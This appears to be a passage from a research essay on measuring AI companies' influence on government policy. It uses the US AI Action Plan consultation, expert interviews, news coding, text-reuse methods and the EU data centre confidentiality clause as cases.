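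Without the legal argument, the case for influence depends on how specific the matches are. The most specific ones concern permitting. OpenAI asked for "categorical exclusions" under the National Environmental Policy Act, which exempt whole classes of project from detailed environmental study, and the Plan promised new ones for data centres. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the part of the Clean Water Act that covers building on wetlands and streams, and the Plan said the government should explore one.

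The general aim of faster permits is weak evidence of company influence, because the president's energy orders of 20 January 2025 had already told agencies to speed them up. The choice of legal tool is better evidence, since officials had many to choose from. But the government already used these tools for other kinds of project, so an official who wanted data centres built quickly could have thought of them unprompted. A researcher could search the consultation archive to see how many other commenters proposed the same permit, and look for it in government documents from before March 2025. If the idea first appears in Meta's comment, Dinesh's reading becomes much more likely.

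For open models, Dinesh argues that Meta was probably a heavy influence because no other top AI company discussed the subject. That depends on the sample, since IBM, which isn't one of the seven companies, also argued in the consultation against overly strict rules on open models. The argument also depends on the administration not already favouring open models, and Dinesh doesn't compare the Plan with what the president's advisers had said about them before Meta wrote. If the advisers had already backed open models in public, officials' own preferences could explain the match. If they had been silent or hostile, it would be much more likely that Meta changed their minds.

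The study also can't produce an overall score, because it doesn't list the requests that were left out of the Plan. A company that made 40 requests and saw five granted would look influential in a study that discussed only those five. The study also doesn't cover trade associations, through which companies lobby too. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses and government sources at more than twice the rate. They suggest that companies send informal comments and leave the legal case to their associations.

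### The same Plan, compared with 755 comments

The IAPP compared the Plan with a much broader group of comments, the roughly 755 from organisations rather than private individuals. These organisations included companies, non-profits, state and local bodies, professional associations and academics. Three common requests clearly appeared in the Plan: more AI education and training, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and the private sector. Many organisations had also asked the government to keep or build on NIST's voluntary risk framework. The Plan gave NIST a lot of work but ordered it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from that framework.

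The Plan did not act on three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It also contained priorities that few organisations had raised. Only a handful of commenters considered the fight against "woke AI" important, yet the White House made it a top priority and issued an executive order on it the same day. Because hardly anyone asked for this priority and it fits the president's politics, it is good evidence that officials brought their own agenda.

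Dinesh and the IAPP interpret some of the Plan's passages differently. Dinesh counts faster permits as a company success, whereas the IAPP says the Plan went further on permits than commenters had suggested. Dinesh treats the pressure on state AI laws as a response to Amazon, Google and OpenAI, while the IAPP lists it among the Plan's new ideas and connects it to an attempt in Congress to block state regulation. The disagreement comes mostly from who counts as a commenter, since a request from six large AI companies can go unnoticed among 755 submissions.

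The difference is useful because a request that almost everyone made is weak evidence of any one group's influence. When a government grants something that mainly large companies wanted and most other organisations didn't mention, there are fewer possible sources for the idea. For permits, the main candidates are the companies and the administration's own energy policy. Neither study tries to decide between them.

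The right outcome to measure is also not obvious. The Plan doesn't discuss copyright, but when the president announced it, he said that copyright enforcement shouldn't hold back innovation. Some commenters had said much the same. A researcher who scored only the Plan would record no success for these commenters on copyright, although the president had publicly supported their position.

Most of these matches have little to do with how the government ranks AI risks. Permits, state laws and open models are about how freely companies can build and sell AI. Evaluations come closest, since Amazon and Anthropic wanted tests for national security risks and the Plan supported such tests. But the government already had an institute for testing models, which had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so existing policy was already close to what the companies wanted. The IAPP found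 only minor references to guardrails in the Plan, including investment in understanding how AI systems work so that people can control them better.

Preference attainment is also a poor way to test whether developers kept loss-of-control risk off the agenda. The method requires a stated request, and a company that wants officials to ignore a danger is unlikely to put that in writing. Neither the Plan nor most of the developers' submissions discussed loss of control at length, and the method can't score an omission that two documents share.

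### What insiders say

Much lobbying is never publicly archived, so some researchers interview people who have observed it. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. They showed each one a table of ways that industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which ways mattered most in AI. The experts mentioned six ways most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
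|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Workshops that tell policymakers which harms matter; company safety policies offered as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Research funding and computing power that steer what academics study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data while publicising good uses |
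| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to well-known executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Agenda-setting is the channel of influence closest to the critics' claim about risk priorities. An expert at a UK think tank said companies host events for policymakers that "frame the question" of which AI harms and risks are salient. An executive at a US think tank said companies' voluntary commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else and the government tends to lose if it argues on their terms.

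Interviewees can report what companies tried, who was in the room and which arguments they heard, none of which appears in a consultation archive. The numbers in the table are weaker evidence. They are counts of the interviews in which experts called a channel important, so they measure a shared impression of where influence happens, and the interviewers supplied the list of channels. Agenda-setting is also a broad label that an expert could apply to almost any company statement about AI that officials heard.

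The choice of interviewees limits the results further. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The two interviewees with government backgrounds were a current and a former congressional staffer, and the others came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. As far as their listed roles show, none represented the security agencies or the offices that run AI testing, where officials could have said that they worried about misuse before any company mentioned it. A sample without these officials was likely to reveal more about company influence than about officials' own preferences.

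Despite what the table might suggest, most interviewees didn't believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and few mentioned large companies using regulation to keep out competitors. The interviews took place before the second Trump administration took office and before the UK and US renamed their testing institutes, so the study can show which arguments companies were already making in early 2024 but can't explain decisions made in 2025.

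Wei and colleagues also collected figures on access. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, according to one interviewee, AI companies accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. This access makes influence possible, but on its own it doesn't show who prevailed, because a company may ask for the most meetings when it is losing an argument.

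### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. About half of the articles also contained an argument defending the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

The team wrote in its online summary that all 100 articles came from around four events: the EU's final negotiations on its AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. According to the paper, that is true of only 75 articles, all from the news agency Reuters. The other 25 came from a collection that the researchers had built up in their own discussions of capture. How common a tactic seems depends heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers'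 collection and 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, the movement of staff between government and companies, appeared in 24% and 5%.

Even the Reuters set was a selective sample of policymaking. The team kept articles whose titles contained words such as "openai", "musk", "antitrust" or "regulat", then chose by hand those relevant to AI regulation. Reporters also write about conflict more readily than about routine decisions in which a company's views made no difference. Reuters articles from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods. This increase may reflect greater company pressure or only more news coverage of it.

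Two people labelled each article. On the first pass they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels on which they couldn't agree. For example, one annotator had labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The other had not, and the team narrowed the definition to explicit threats. Discussion removes careless errors, but the final total of 249 still reflects one group's agreed reading, and another team with the same list might reach a different total.

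The definitions are a more serious problem for using the total as evidence of influence. One of the 27 mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing", which the paper defines as repeating industry positions, or considering only those, while diminishing others. A coder who reads that an official made the same argument as a company can apply this label without knowing who made it first. Carpenter's objection applies here because the label counts agreement as capture. Other common labels cover breaches or disputed readings of copyright, privacy and competition law, which may be serious but don't show that a company changed a policy.

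Birhane and colleagues say that their study doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs or establish what causes it. According to a comment in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, though one seems to hint at the other. Their paper is more useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for in a particular decision, including some that leave no trace in a submission.

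### Cases in which companies lost

Neither the interviews nor the news study compares decisions that companies won with decisions they lost. Without that comparison, heavy lobbying in the decisions they won doesn't prove that lobbying worked. If companies lobbied hard in nine out of ten decisions that went their way and in nine out of ten that went against them, lobbying can't explain why they won some and lost others.

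Researchers can study cases in which AI companies didn't get the policies they wanted. The attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill failed, although several developers wanted federal rules to replace state ones. Google, OpenAI and Meta didn't get the looser export controls they had asked for. A dataset for studying company influence would need to include every decision on which AI companies took a position, whatever the result.

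Lobbying records could be a starting point. Dinesh used data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, to count the bills on which eight companies reported lobbying in 2024. The total was 401, of which 84 had AI or a related term in the title. These totals add up each company's count, so a bill that both Microsoft and Google lobbied on is counted twice. Searching titles also misses AI provisions inside larger bills, such as defence budgets.

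A researcher could track what happened to each of these bills, but most bills in Congress never become law, whether or not a company opposes them. A company that opposes a bill will therefore usually appear to win. To measure the company's influence, a researcher would have to compare that bill with similar bills that no company opposed.

Lobbying spending is an even rougher guide to influence. According to Dinesh's figures, Meta spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying across all subjects between 2020 and the summer of 2025, while Anthropic spent $1.4 million. Yet the Plan matched Anthropic's preference on export controls. This is only one case, but it shows why researchers shouldn't use lobbying budgets as a measure of influence.

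### Safety research as an argument against regulation

Companies can also affect policy through the technical work they show to governments. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers' safety practices can steer regulators away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. They discuss open model releases, tests for dangerous abilities, and alignment techniques.

Yew and Judge's most developed example is testing. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They also describe the science behind the tests as "nascent", and use that as a reason for governments to fund research and hold off on detailed rules. OpenAI made the point about nascent science to the US government in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047, a California bill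 on advanced models, that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge describe a loop in which more research makes the tests look more scientific, which makes the voluntary system look sufficient.

Yew and Judge read company and government documents closely and explain what purpose the arguments could serve. They don't claim that the safety techniques fail or that companies are insincere about them. Some of their examples suggest an effect on policy but don't establish one. For instance, Google asked EU lawmakers to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law contains an exemption for open-source systems. But the exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, banned uses or certain transparency duties, so Google got less than it asked for. Lawmakers could also have had their own reasons to protect open-source software,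 a possibility that weakens every preference attainment result.

Some developers have asked for binding rules, as Anthropic did on testing in the Action Plan consultation. In his letter on SB 1047, Amodei also judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so the letter is a weak example of a company using safety science to resist legislation.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that large parts of the industry strongly opposed SB 1047, although the bill required only basic documentation and review, and only for a narrow class of the most advanced models. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about why companies ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely want to protect public health and safety. Another thought a large company may want the law to require what it already does, which would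 cost it little and force competitors to catch up.

A researcher can check the second explanation by comparing the rule a company requests with what it already does. If a developer asks for compulsory tests that it already runs, the request is weak evidence that it would accept burdensome rules. If it asks for outside inspectors with the power to block a release, and has never allowed that before, self-interest is a less convincing explanation. Either way, requests for binding rules show that not all developers have pushed governments towards voluntary standards.

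Yew and Judge focus mainly on whether rules are voluntary, but their argument may also apply to which dangers governments put first. If officials accept that they should act only on risks that tests can measure, they will give lower priority to dangers with immature tests. Testers can already check whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, while tests for whether a model would deceive its developers are less settled. The focus on "demonstrable risks" at CAISI, the US testing centre, fits that pattern. That focus could have come from developers describing the science as nascent, or from officials in the new administration who distrusted speculative warnings about AI.

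## Can shared wording show that an official text came from a company?

Two organisations can easily want the same policy without any contact, but they are unlikely to describe it in the same thirty words. Researchers therefore use software similar to a plagiarism checker to look for text reuse, meaning passages that two documents share verbatim or nearly so. If officials at CAISI had taken the phrase "demonstrable risks" from a company's letter, a search of earlier company letters might find it.

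Shared wording doesn't show whether the government copied the company, the company copied the government, or both copied a third document. Software finds matches quickly, and most of the work is ruling out the last two possibilities.

### How the software finds shared passages

The researcher first converts every document to plain text and removes anything that would interrupt a match, such as page numbers, footnote markers, word breaks at line ends, and usually capitalization and punctuation.

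Next, the program cuts each text into overlapping word sequences of a fixed length. With a length of five, the eight-word sentence "We must stop hostile actors building biological weapons" gives four sequences, the first two being "We must stop hostile actors" and "must stop hostile actors building". The sequences overlap because a copied phrase can begin at any word.

The program then uses these sequences to pick candidate pairs, because comparing every pair of sentences in detail would take too long. If a government plan had 500 sentences and the 10,068 comments on the US AI Action Plan averaged 50 sentences each, there would be about 250 million pairs. The program keeps an index of where each sequence occurs and selects only the pairs with some sequences in common.

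Text-matching software compares each remaining pair of documents word by word, often with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which was devised in 1981 to find similar stretches of genetic material. The algorithm uses local alignment, finding the best-matching stretch in two texts and ignoring the rest, so it can detect a single paragraph shared by a ten-page submission and a ninety-page plan. It gives points for matching words and deducts points for changed, added or missing ones, so it can still match passages that have small edits.

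Suppose a company writes "stop hostile actors building biological weapons" and a ministry later writes "hostile groups building new biological weapons". A match earns 2 points, and a changed or skipped word costs 1. The program fills in a grid using this rule:

H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1}

H(i, j) is the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of the company's text and word j of the ministry's. The score s is 2 if the two words match and −1 if they differ. The zero lets the program drop a poor alignment and start a new one at any point. Cells outside the grid count as zero.

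| | hostile | groups | building | new | biological | weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **hostile** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **actors** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **building** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **biological** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **weapons** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The highest score, 6, is in the bottom right corner, and working back from there shows how the program reached it. "Hostile" added 2 points, and the change from "actors" to "groups" cut the score to 1. "Building" raised it to 3, the ministry's extra word "new" cut it to 2, and "biological" and "weapons" brought it to 6. Six identical words would have scored 12, so this match gets half the maximum.

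But the program might never have compared these two phrases. They share no three-word sequence, so a filter for shared five-word sequences would have discarded the pair. A filter for two-word sequences would have kept it because both phrases contain "biological weapons", but it would also have kept a large share of all writing about AI and security. The researcher has to choose a length between these extremes and should report how the results change with it.

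Long passages also get higher raw scores. A 60-word passage in which the copier changed every fourth word scores 45 × 2 − 15 = 75, while six words copied exactly score 12. Researchers therefore set a minimum length and a minimum share of the highest possible score.

Researchers then remove matches that aren't evidence of borrowing. Respondents copy the consultation's questions, cite laws by full title and end with the same courtesies. A researcher can delete any phrase that appears in many unrelated documents and compare both texts with the relevant statutes to find quoted law. Someone then has to read the remaining matches in context, since a ministry may quote a company to disagree with it.

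Political scientists have used these methods for about a decade. John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp (2015) traced passages between bills in the US Congress to see where the ideas in a law came from. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin used text reuse to search state legislation for wording from the model bills of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings companies and state legislators together. Both studies had an advantage over research on AI policy because bills are formal documents that legislatures publish and date.

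Pagliari and Young (2020), in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, compared public comments on a wide range of European Commission proposals. They ran the Smith-Waterman algorithm on every pair of sentences from different responses to the same consultation. In one example, letters from two Austrian business associations shared whole paragraphs, except that one wrote "The Austrian insurance industry welcomes" and the other "The industry welcomes". Both letters also quoted the EU's insurance regulator word for word, and Pagliari and Young took steps to exclude such matches. They found that text sharing was particularly associated with groups outside business, so researchers who find companies sharing text should check whether their opponents do too. The method can't detect passages that one group translated from another language, which is a serious gap for research on Brussels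 or comparisons between countries.

### Finding paraphrases

A careful official rewrites what he or she borrows. To catch this, researchers measure how similar two passages are overall, without requiring the words to be in the same order. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each passage as a list of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In the simplest version, the numbers record how often each word occurs. The top of the fraction multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for length. The company's and the ministry's phrases above each contain six different words and share four, so their similarity is 4 / (√6 × √6), or about 0.67. Texts with no words in common get 0, and texts with the same words in the same proportions get 1.

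Word counts miss true paraphrases. "Terrorists might use a chatbot to make a pathogen" shares no words with either phrase, although its meaning is close. Sentence embeddings address this problem. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, typically several hundred, and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The researcher then calculates the cosine similarity of the lists.

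This approach finds more real borrowing but many more false matches. Two security agencies that have never been in touch will both write about hostile groups and pathogens, and an embedding will place their sentences close together because the subject is the same. Opposite positions can also look alike. "Developers should be liable for misuse" and "Developers should not be liable for misuse" have a similarity of 0.93 on word counts, and embeddings often have trouble with negation too. This is a problem because liability is one of the issues on which companies' requests differ enough to be useful evidence.

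Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, tried matching texts by meaning on a large scale. They downloaded 766,437 documents from lobby groups' websites, kept the English ones, and used a classifier to pick out 48,970 position papers from 2,558 groups. They compared these with 51,432 speeches from the parliament's 2014–2019 term and with amendments its members proposed. They used both similarity and entailment, which tests whether one statement follows from another and so can help separate agreement from overlap in subject.

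Nobody has a list of which politicians took ideas from which lobby groups, so Suresh and colleagues checked the links they found against retweets and published meetings. Their best method had an AUC of 0.77, which means it would rank a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy would still leave many errors in a list of named politicians, and the team published only aggregate results to avoid harming anyone's reputation. They also say that a link shows only that two parties probably had similar views on an issue, and that anyone who suspects influence has to read the matched texts.

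To compare amendments with position papers, the team asked a language model to write a sentence that a lobby group in favour of each amendment might have written. The model tended to invent things when an amendment added or deleted an entire article, so the team used only amendments that modified existing text. This would be a problem for studying risk priorities, because someone looking for company influence would be especially interested in new paragraphs.

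### Ruling out other explanations

Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying when the same words would be unlikely to appear without it. If half of all documents on AI security contain a phrase, finding it in both a company's submission and an official text can at most double the odds that one side copied the other. If only one document in a thousand would contain it by chance, the match can multiply those odds by up to a thousand. Researchers need comparison documents to estimate these likelihood ratios.

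Submissions from the company's opponents show which phrases are common in discussions of the subject. If a civil liberties group and a chip maker both write "malicious actors", an official could have picked up the phrase anywhere. Documents from before the consultation show which phrases were already in use, and earlier texts from the same government show which ones officials had used. In the Action Plan consultation, for example, a match on "dominance" would suggest that companies copied the government, because the government's order had used the word first.

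In a hypothetical case, a ministry's AI strategy and a company's submission contain almost the same 24-word sentence, warning that AI could let one person do work that once required a skilled team. The alignment score is nearly perfect. But a researcher finds the sentence in 40 other submissions to the same consultation, including one from a campaign group that opposed everything else the company wanted. The researcher also finds it in a report that the ministry's own scientific adviser wrote three years earlier. The company had changed the adviser's word "skilled" to "expert", but the strategy has "skilled". The ministry therefore almost certainly took the sentence from its adviser's report, so the match is no longer evidence that the company supplied it.

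Small differences in wording, such as "skilled" versus "expert", are often the best evidence of who copied whom. If an official text repeats a company's spelling mistake, wrong date or misquoted law, its author almost certainly had the company's text or a copy of it. Dates help too, but publication dates can mislead. A company may have emailed a paragraph to an official a year before submitting it to a public consultation, so officials could publish the wording first even though the company wrote it.

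Some matches come from a shared drafter. A law firm, consultant or think tank may write for both a company and a ministry, or an official may bring along text from a previous job. A company can also send its own wording through several trade associations. Pagliari and Young found that groups with more ties to associations were more likely to share text. If five associations propose the same clause and one company belongs to all of them, a researcher shouldn't count them as five independent sources, though an official may take their agreement as a sign of broad support.

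Companies can also produce apparent agreement through groups they fund. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied US federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were also closer to the company's comments when non-profits it had recently funded had commented too. This pattern is consistent with companies buying support or with companies funding groups that already agreed with them, though the timing of the grants makes the second less convincing as a full explanation. For AI, a researcher would need to know which think tanks and academic centres developers fund before treating them as independent.

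AI writing tools make both shared wording and its absence weaker evidence. Two people who ask the same chatbot to explain the risks of AI may get similar sentences, so a match in recent documents is less surprising than it would have been in 2015. An official can also have a chatbot rewrite a company's paragraph so thoroughly that word matching fails. If officials used a model to summarise submissions, a company's phrase could reach an official draft without anyone choosing that company's view. Researchers can test whether chatbots tend to produce a shared phrase by asking several of them the relevant question many times and counting how often the phrase appears, but there is no equally simple test for deliberate rewording.

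### How lobbyists' wording entered the EU's data centre rules

The strongest AI-related example concerns secrecy about data centres' energy and water use, not the ranking of AI risks. In 2023 the EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive to require operators of larger data centres to publish information such as their energy and water use, except for trade secrets and other legally protected information. The European Commission then had to set out the details in a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators.

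The first draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), is dated 11 December 2023. It said the reported figures would be public "in an aggregated manner", as totals for each country and for the EU. It contained no rule on how officials should handle requests for a single data centre's figures.

On 15 January 2024 the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2024), whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, responded to the consultation. It worried that "competitors and NGOs" could obtain the data from the Commission through access requests. To prevent this, it proposed wording for a new recital (an introductory paragraph giving reasons for a law) and a new paragraph in Article 5. The final text of 14 March, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), included both additions.

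| Provision | Draft, December 2023 | DIGITALEUROPE, January 2024 | Adopted text, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish national and EU totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recital explaining why data must stay confidential | None | New recital after number 11 | Recital 12 |
| Duty to keep data confidential, with legal grounds for refusing requests | None | New paragraph after Article 5(4) | Article 5(5) |
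| Same secrecy for the sustainability scores calculated from the data | None | Requested | Left out |
| Erase the data within two years | None | Requested | Left out |
| Operators report computer rooms' floor area | Yes | Asked to remove | Yes |

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches lobbying, and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems, compared the texts. In AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, they report that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had proposed identical amendments and accuse the Commission of pasting them in. The journalism group Investigate Europe published the findings with partners in nine countries on 17 April 2026.

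The alignment is very strong. The second sentence of Article 5(5) declares the data to be confidential information "affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres". All 49 words of the sentence that DIGITALEUROPE proposed appear there in the same order. The Commission added 17 words, all in the formal citations of two laws. Under the scoring above, the match scores 98 − 17 = 81 out of 98 possible points. A careful researcher would remove the legal citations from both texts, which leaves a run of 18 identical words.

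The recital contains an even longer match of 44 consecutive words, but it is weaker evidence than its length suggests because much of it restates the directive. The reasoning the two texts share is stronger evidence. Both start from the rule that legally protected information must not be published, add that the database is public only in aggregate, and conclude that the reported indicators must be kept confidential. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the directive protects trade secrets and a figure about a data centre isn't necessarily one. The new passages also appear in the same places in both documents, directly after recital 11 and after Article 5(4).

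The Commission edited the wording. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*, a republished Guardian report, puts the difference from DIGITALEUROPE's version at "just a couple of words", but it is larger. Officials limited the clause to figures "for individual data centres", so it no longer conflicted with publishing totals, and dropped the reference to calculated scores. They also gave the directive's correct number, 2023/1791, where DIGITALEUROPE had written 2023/1719. If that mistake had survived in the law, the copying would have been almost impossible to deny. The edits suggest that someone at the Commission read the proposal closely, so "copied and pasted" isn't quite right, although the source of the wording is hardly in doubt.

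The comparison documents also support the critics' case. The December draft had no such clause, even though it came after three workshops and many meetings with stakeholders. The Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA) asked in its feedback for the opposite, the public release of detailed environmental data. So the clause was not standard language on the subject, and not everyone wanted it.

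Commission spokeswoman Anna-Kaisa Itkonen said, "We reject the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying", according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The Commission also told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal (*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, 2026). An unnamed EU official said that the Commission had received many comments on the topic and "adopted a text reflecting it, as per usual practice". Microsoft said that it supports greater transparency about data centres and is taking steps towards more openness "while protecting confidential business information". It didn't say in that statement who had drafted the clause. DIGITALEUROPE did not respond to the journalists.

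The Commission's argument that it had always planned for confidentiality has some support. The draft already limited publication to totals. DIGITALEUROPE's submission also cites a June 2023 draft report from the Commission's technical study, which had marked data traffic and the amounts of data a centre stores and processes as non-public. Schmidt and Joyner cite unnamed sources close to the matter who say officials feared that operators would stop reporting if the figures for each site became public. If so, the officials had their own reason to want confidentiality, although only 36% of eligible data centres had reported even with the secrecy clause in place.

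But publishing only totals is different from ordering officials to refuse every request, as the new clause did. The December draft would have applied the general rules on access to documents and environmental information to each request. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that confidentiality should be decided case by case. In an email from early 2025, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities of their duty to keep the data confidential and wrote that "all these requests have been so far refused".

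Industry plainly influenced the form of this law. It probably influenced the substance too, but the evidence for that is weaker because officials might have written their own confidentiality clause if nobody had offered one.

The texts also don't establish that Microsoft wrote the clause, although AlgorithmWatch's headline says the company "ghostwrote" the policy. Microsoft may have written it and given it to DIGITALEUROPE, or the association may have written it and its members copied it. The Irish Examiner reports that Video Games Europe, another association Microsoft belongs to, lobbied for the same change. Three submissions asked for secrecy, and each came from Microsoft or an association it belongs to. An association doesn't always speak for every member. For example, in a footnote to DIGITALEUROPE's submission, Danfoss and Siemens disagreed with its request to remove some of the reporting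 requirements.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause from its planned revision of the rules, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). In September the Commission presented a label that will grade data centres from A to G. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports says the label still hides total consumption, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026). The newsroom has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, and a committee will decide in November whether to accept the complaint.

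This case can't be treated as typical. Bram Vranken, a lobbying researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, said he had never seen such a striking example, and critics found it because it was so blatant. It shows that company wording can get into EU law almost intact within two months, but not how often that happens. To estimate the frequency, a researcher would have to compare every submission on a sample of laws, including the many that officials ignored, with the final texts.

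### Where to look in AI risk documents

Comparisons of AI policy often match positions rather than wording. For example, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws including the AI Act, with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. Like preference attainment, this method does not show whether officials already agreed with the companies.

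Several existing collections would allow a test of wording on risk itself:

- The comments on the US AI Action Plan could be compared with the Plan, and with the president's orders and Vance's Paris speech as the earlier government texts.
- NIST's guidance on dual-use models has both public drafts and public comments, so a researcher could look for new passages in later drafts and search for their source.
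- The drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could be compared with company submissions and with the developers' own safety frameworks, some of which were already public when the drafting began.
- In the UK, the documents about the AI Security Institute could be compared with company statements, and with what the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office had published about AI before 2023.

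A good search would concentrate on passages that rank or define dangers. Lists such as "cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons" are too common to be useful. An unusual threshold, order of risks or definition of "loss of control" would be much better evidence, especially if it first appeared in one developer's document and officials later repeated it. The researcher should decide what counts as a match before looking at the results, because anyone who compares enough documents about AI will find some that sound alike.

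A phrase in the UK material may also seem to come from a company when security agencies had been using it in secret assessments for years.

Failing to find a match is even harder to interpret, because a government can adopt a framing without copying its wording. OpenAI's "front door" and NIST's "primary point of contact" share no words, so the alignment program would score them zero whether NIST got the idea from OpenAI or thought of it independently. If a meeting with a developer convinces a minister that terrorists are the main danger, the minister will probably explain this in their own words or leave it to a speechwriter who wasn't at the meeting.

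## Do official drafts change after companies comment?

Officials often publish a draft, take comments on it and then publish a revised text. The draft shows what they intended before the written comments arrived, so researchers can look for later changes. In the EU data centre case, critics could identify the lobbyists' secrecy clause because the Commission's earlier draft did not include it. Researchers can make the same comparison for a whole document by checking whether provisions that companies objected to changed more often than provisions nobody mentioned.

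### How the comparison works

The researcher first splits the draft into provisions, each containing one duty, exemption, definition or listed risk, and records who asked to change each provision and in which direction. The researcher then compares the draft with the revised text to see whether officials kept, reworded, strengthened, weakened or deleted each provision, and what they added. The person who judges the changes should not know who asked for them.

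Suppose a ministry publishes draft AI guidance with 40 provisions. Companies ask it to weaken 10 of them, and the final version weakens six of those. It also weakens six of the other 30, which drew no comments.

excess change = share weakened among provisions that companies targeted − share weakened among the rest

The ministry weakened 60% of the targeted provisions and 20% of the rest, a difference of 40 percentage points. If it would otherwise have weakened the 10 targeted provisions at the same rate as the rest, it would have weakened two of them, so the companies account for about four of the six changes.

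Comparing the companies' requests with the final text alone would make the companies look more successful. If they had also praised eight provisions that were already in the draft, the count would rise to 14 successes, although the draft shows that officials chose those eight before the comments came in.

The calculation depends on the provisions companies target being similar to the others. Companies may concentrate on badly written provisions that officials would have fixed anyway. Officials who expect objections may also start with a tougher draft than they want, so that they have something to concede. If a civil liberties group and a company object to the same provision, the researcher can't tell which of them officials listened to, so the most useful provisions are the ones that only companies wanted to change.

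The design also misses any influence that came before the first draft. If a company has already persuaded officials that misuse is the main danger, the draft will start from that view and the company will have no reason to comment on it. The researcher will find a provision that nobody challenged or changed, just as they would if officials had reached that view themselves. This gap is serious for research on risk priorities because officials usually have to choose which dangers a document covers before writing the rest of it.

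### Evidence from ordinary US rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) used almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001 to test whether agencies changed their proposed rules in the direction commenters wanted. Agencies appeared to alter rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. Because the study measured changes from the proposal, it is better evidence of influence than a match between requests and final rules, though it can't rule out that agencies had other reasons for the changes.

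Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded*, used a much finer unit. They used software and a language model to split the proposed rules from 36 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They then matched 70,075 comments to these obligations and checked what happened to each obligation in the final rule.

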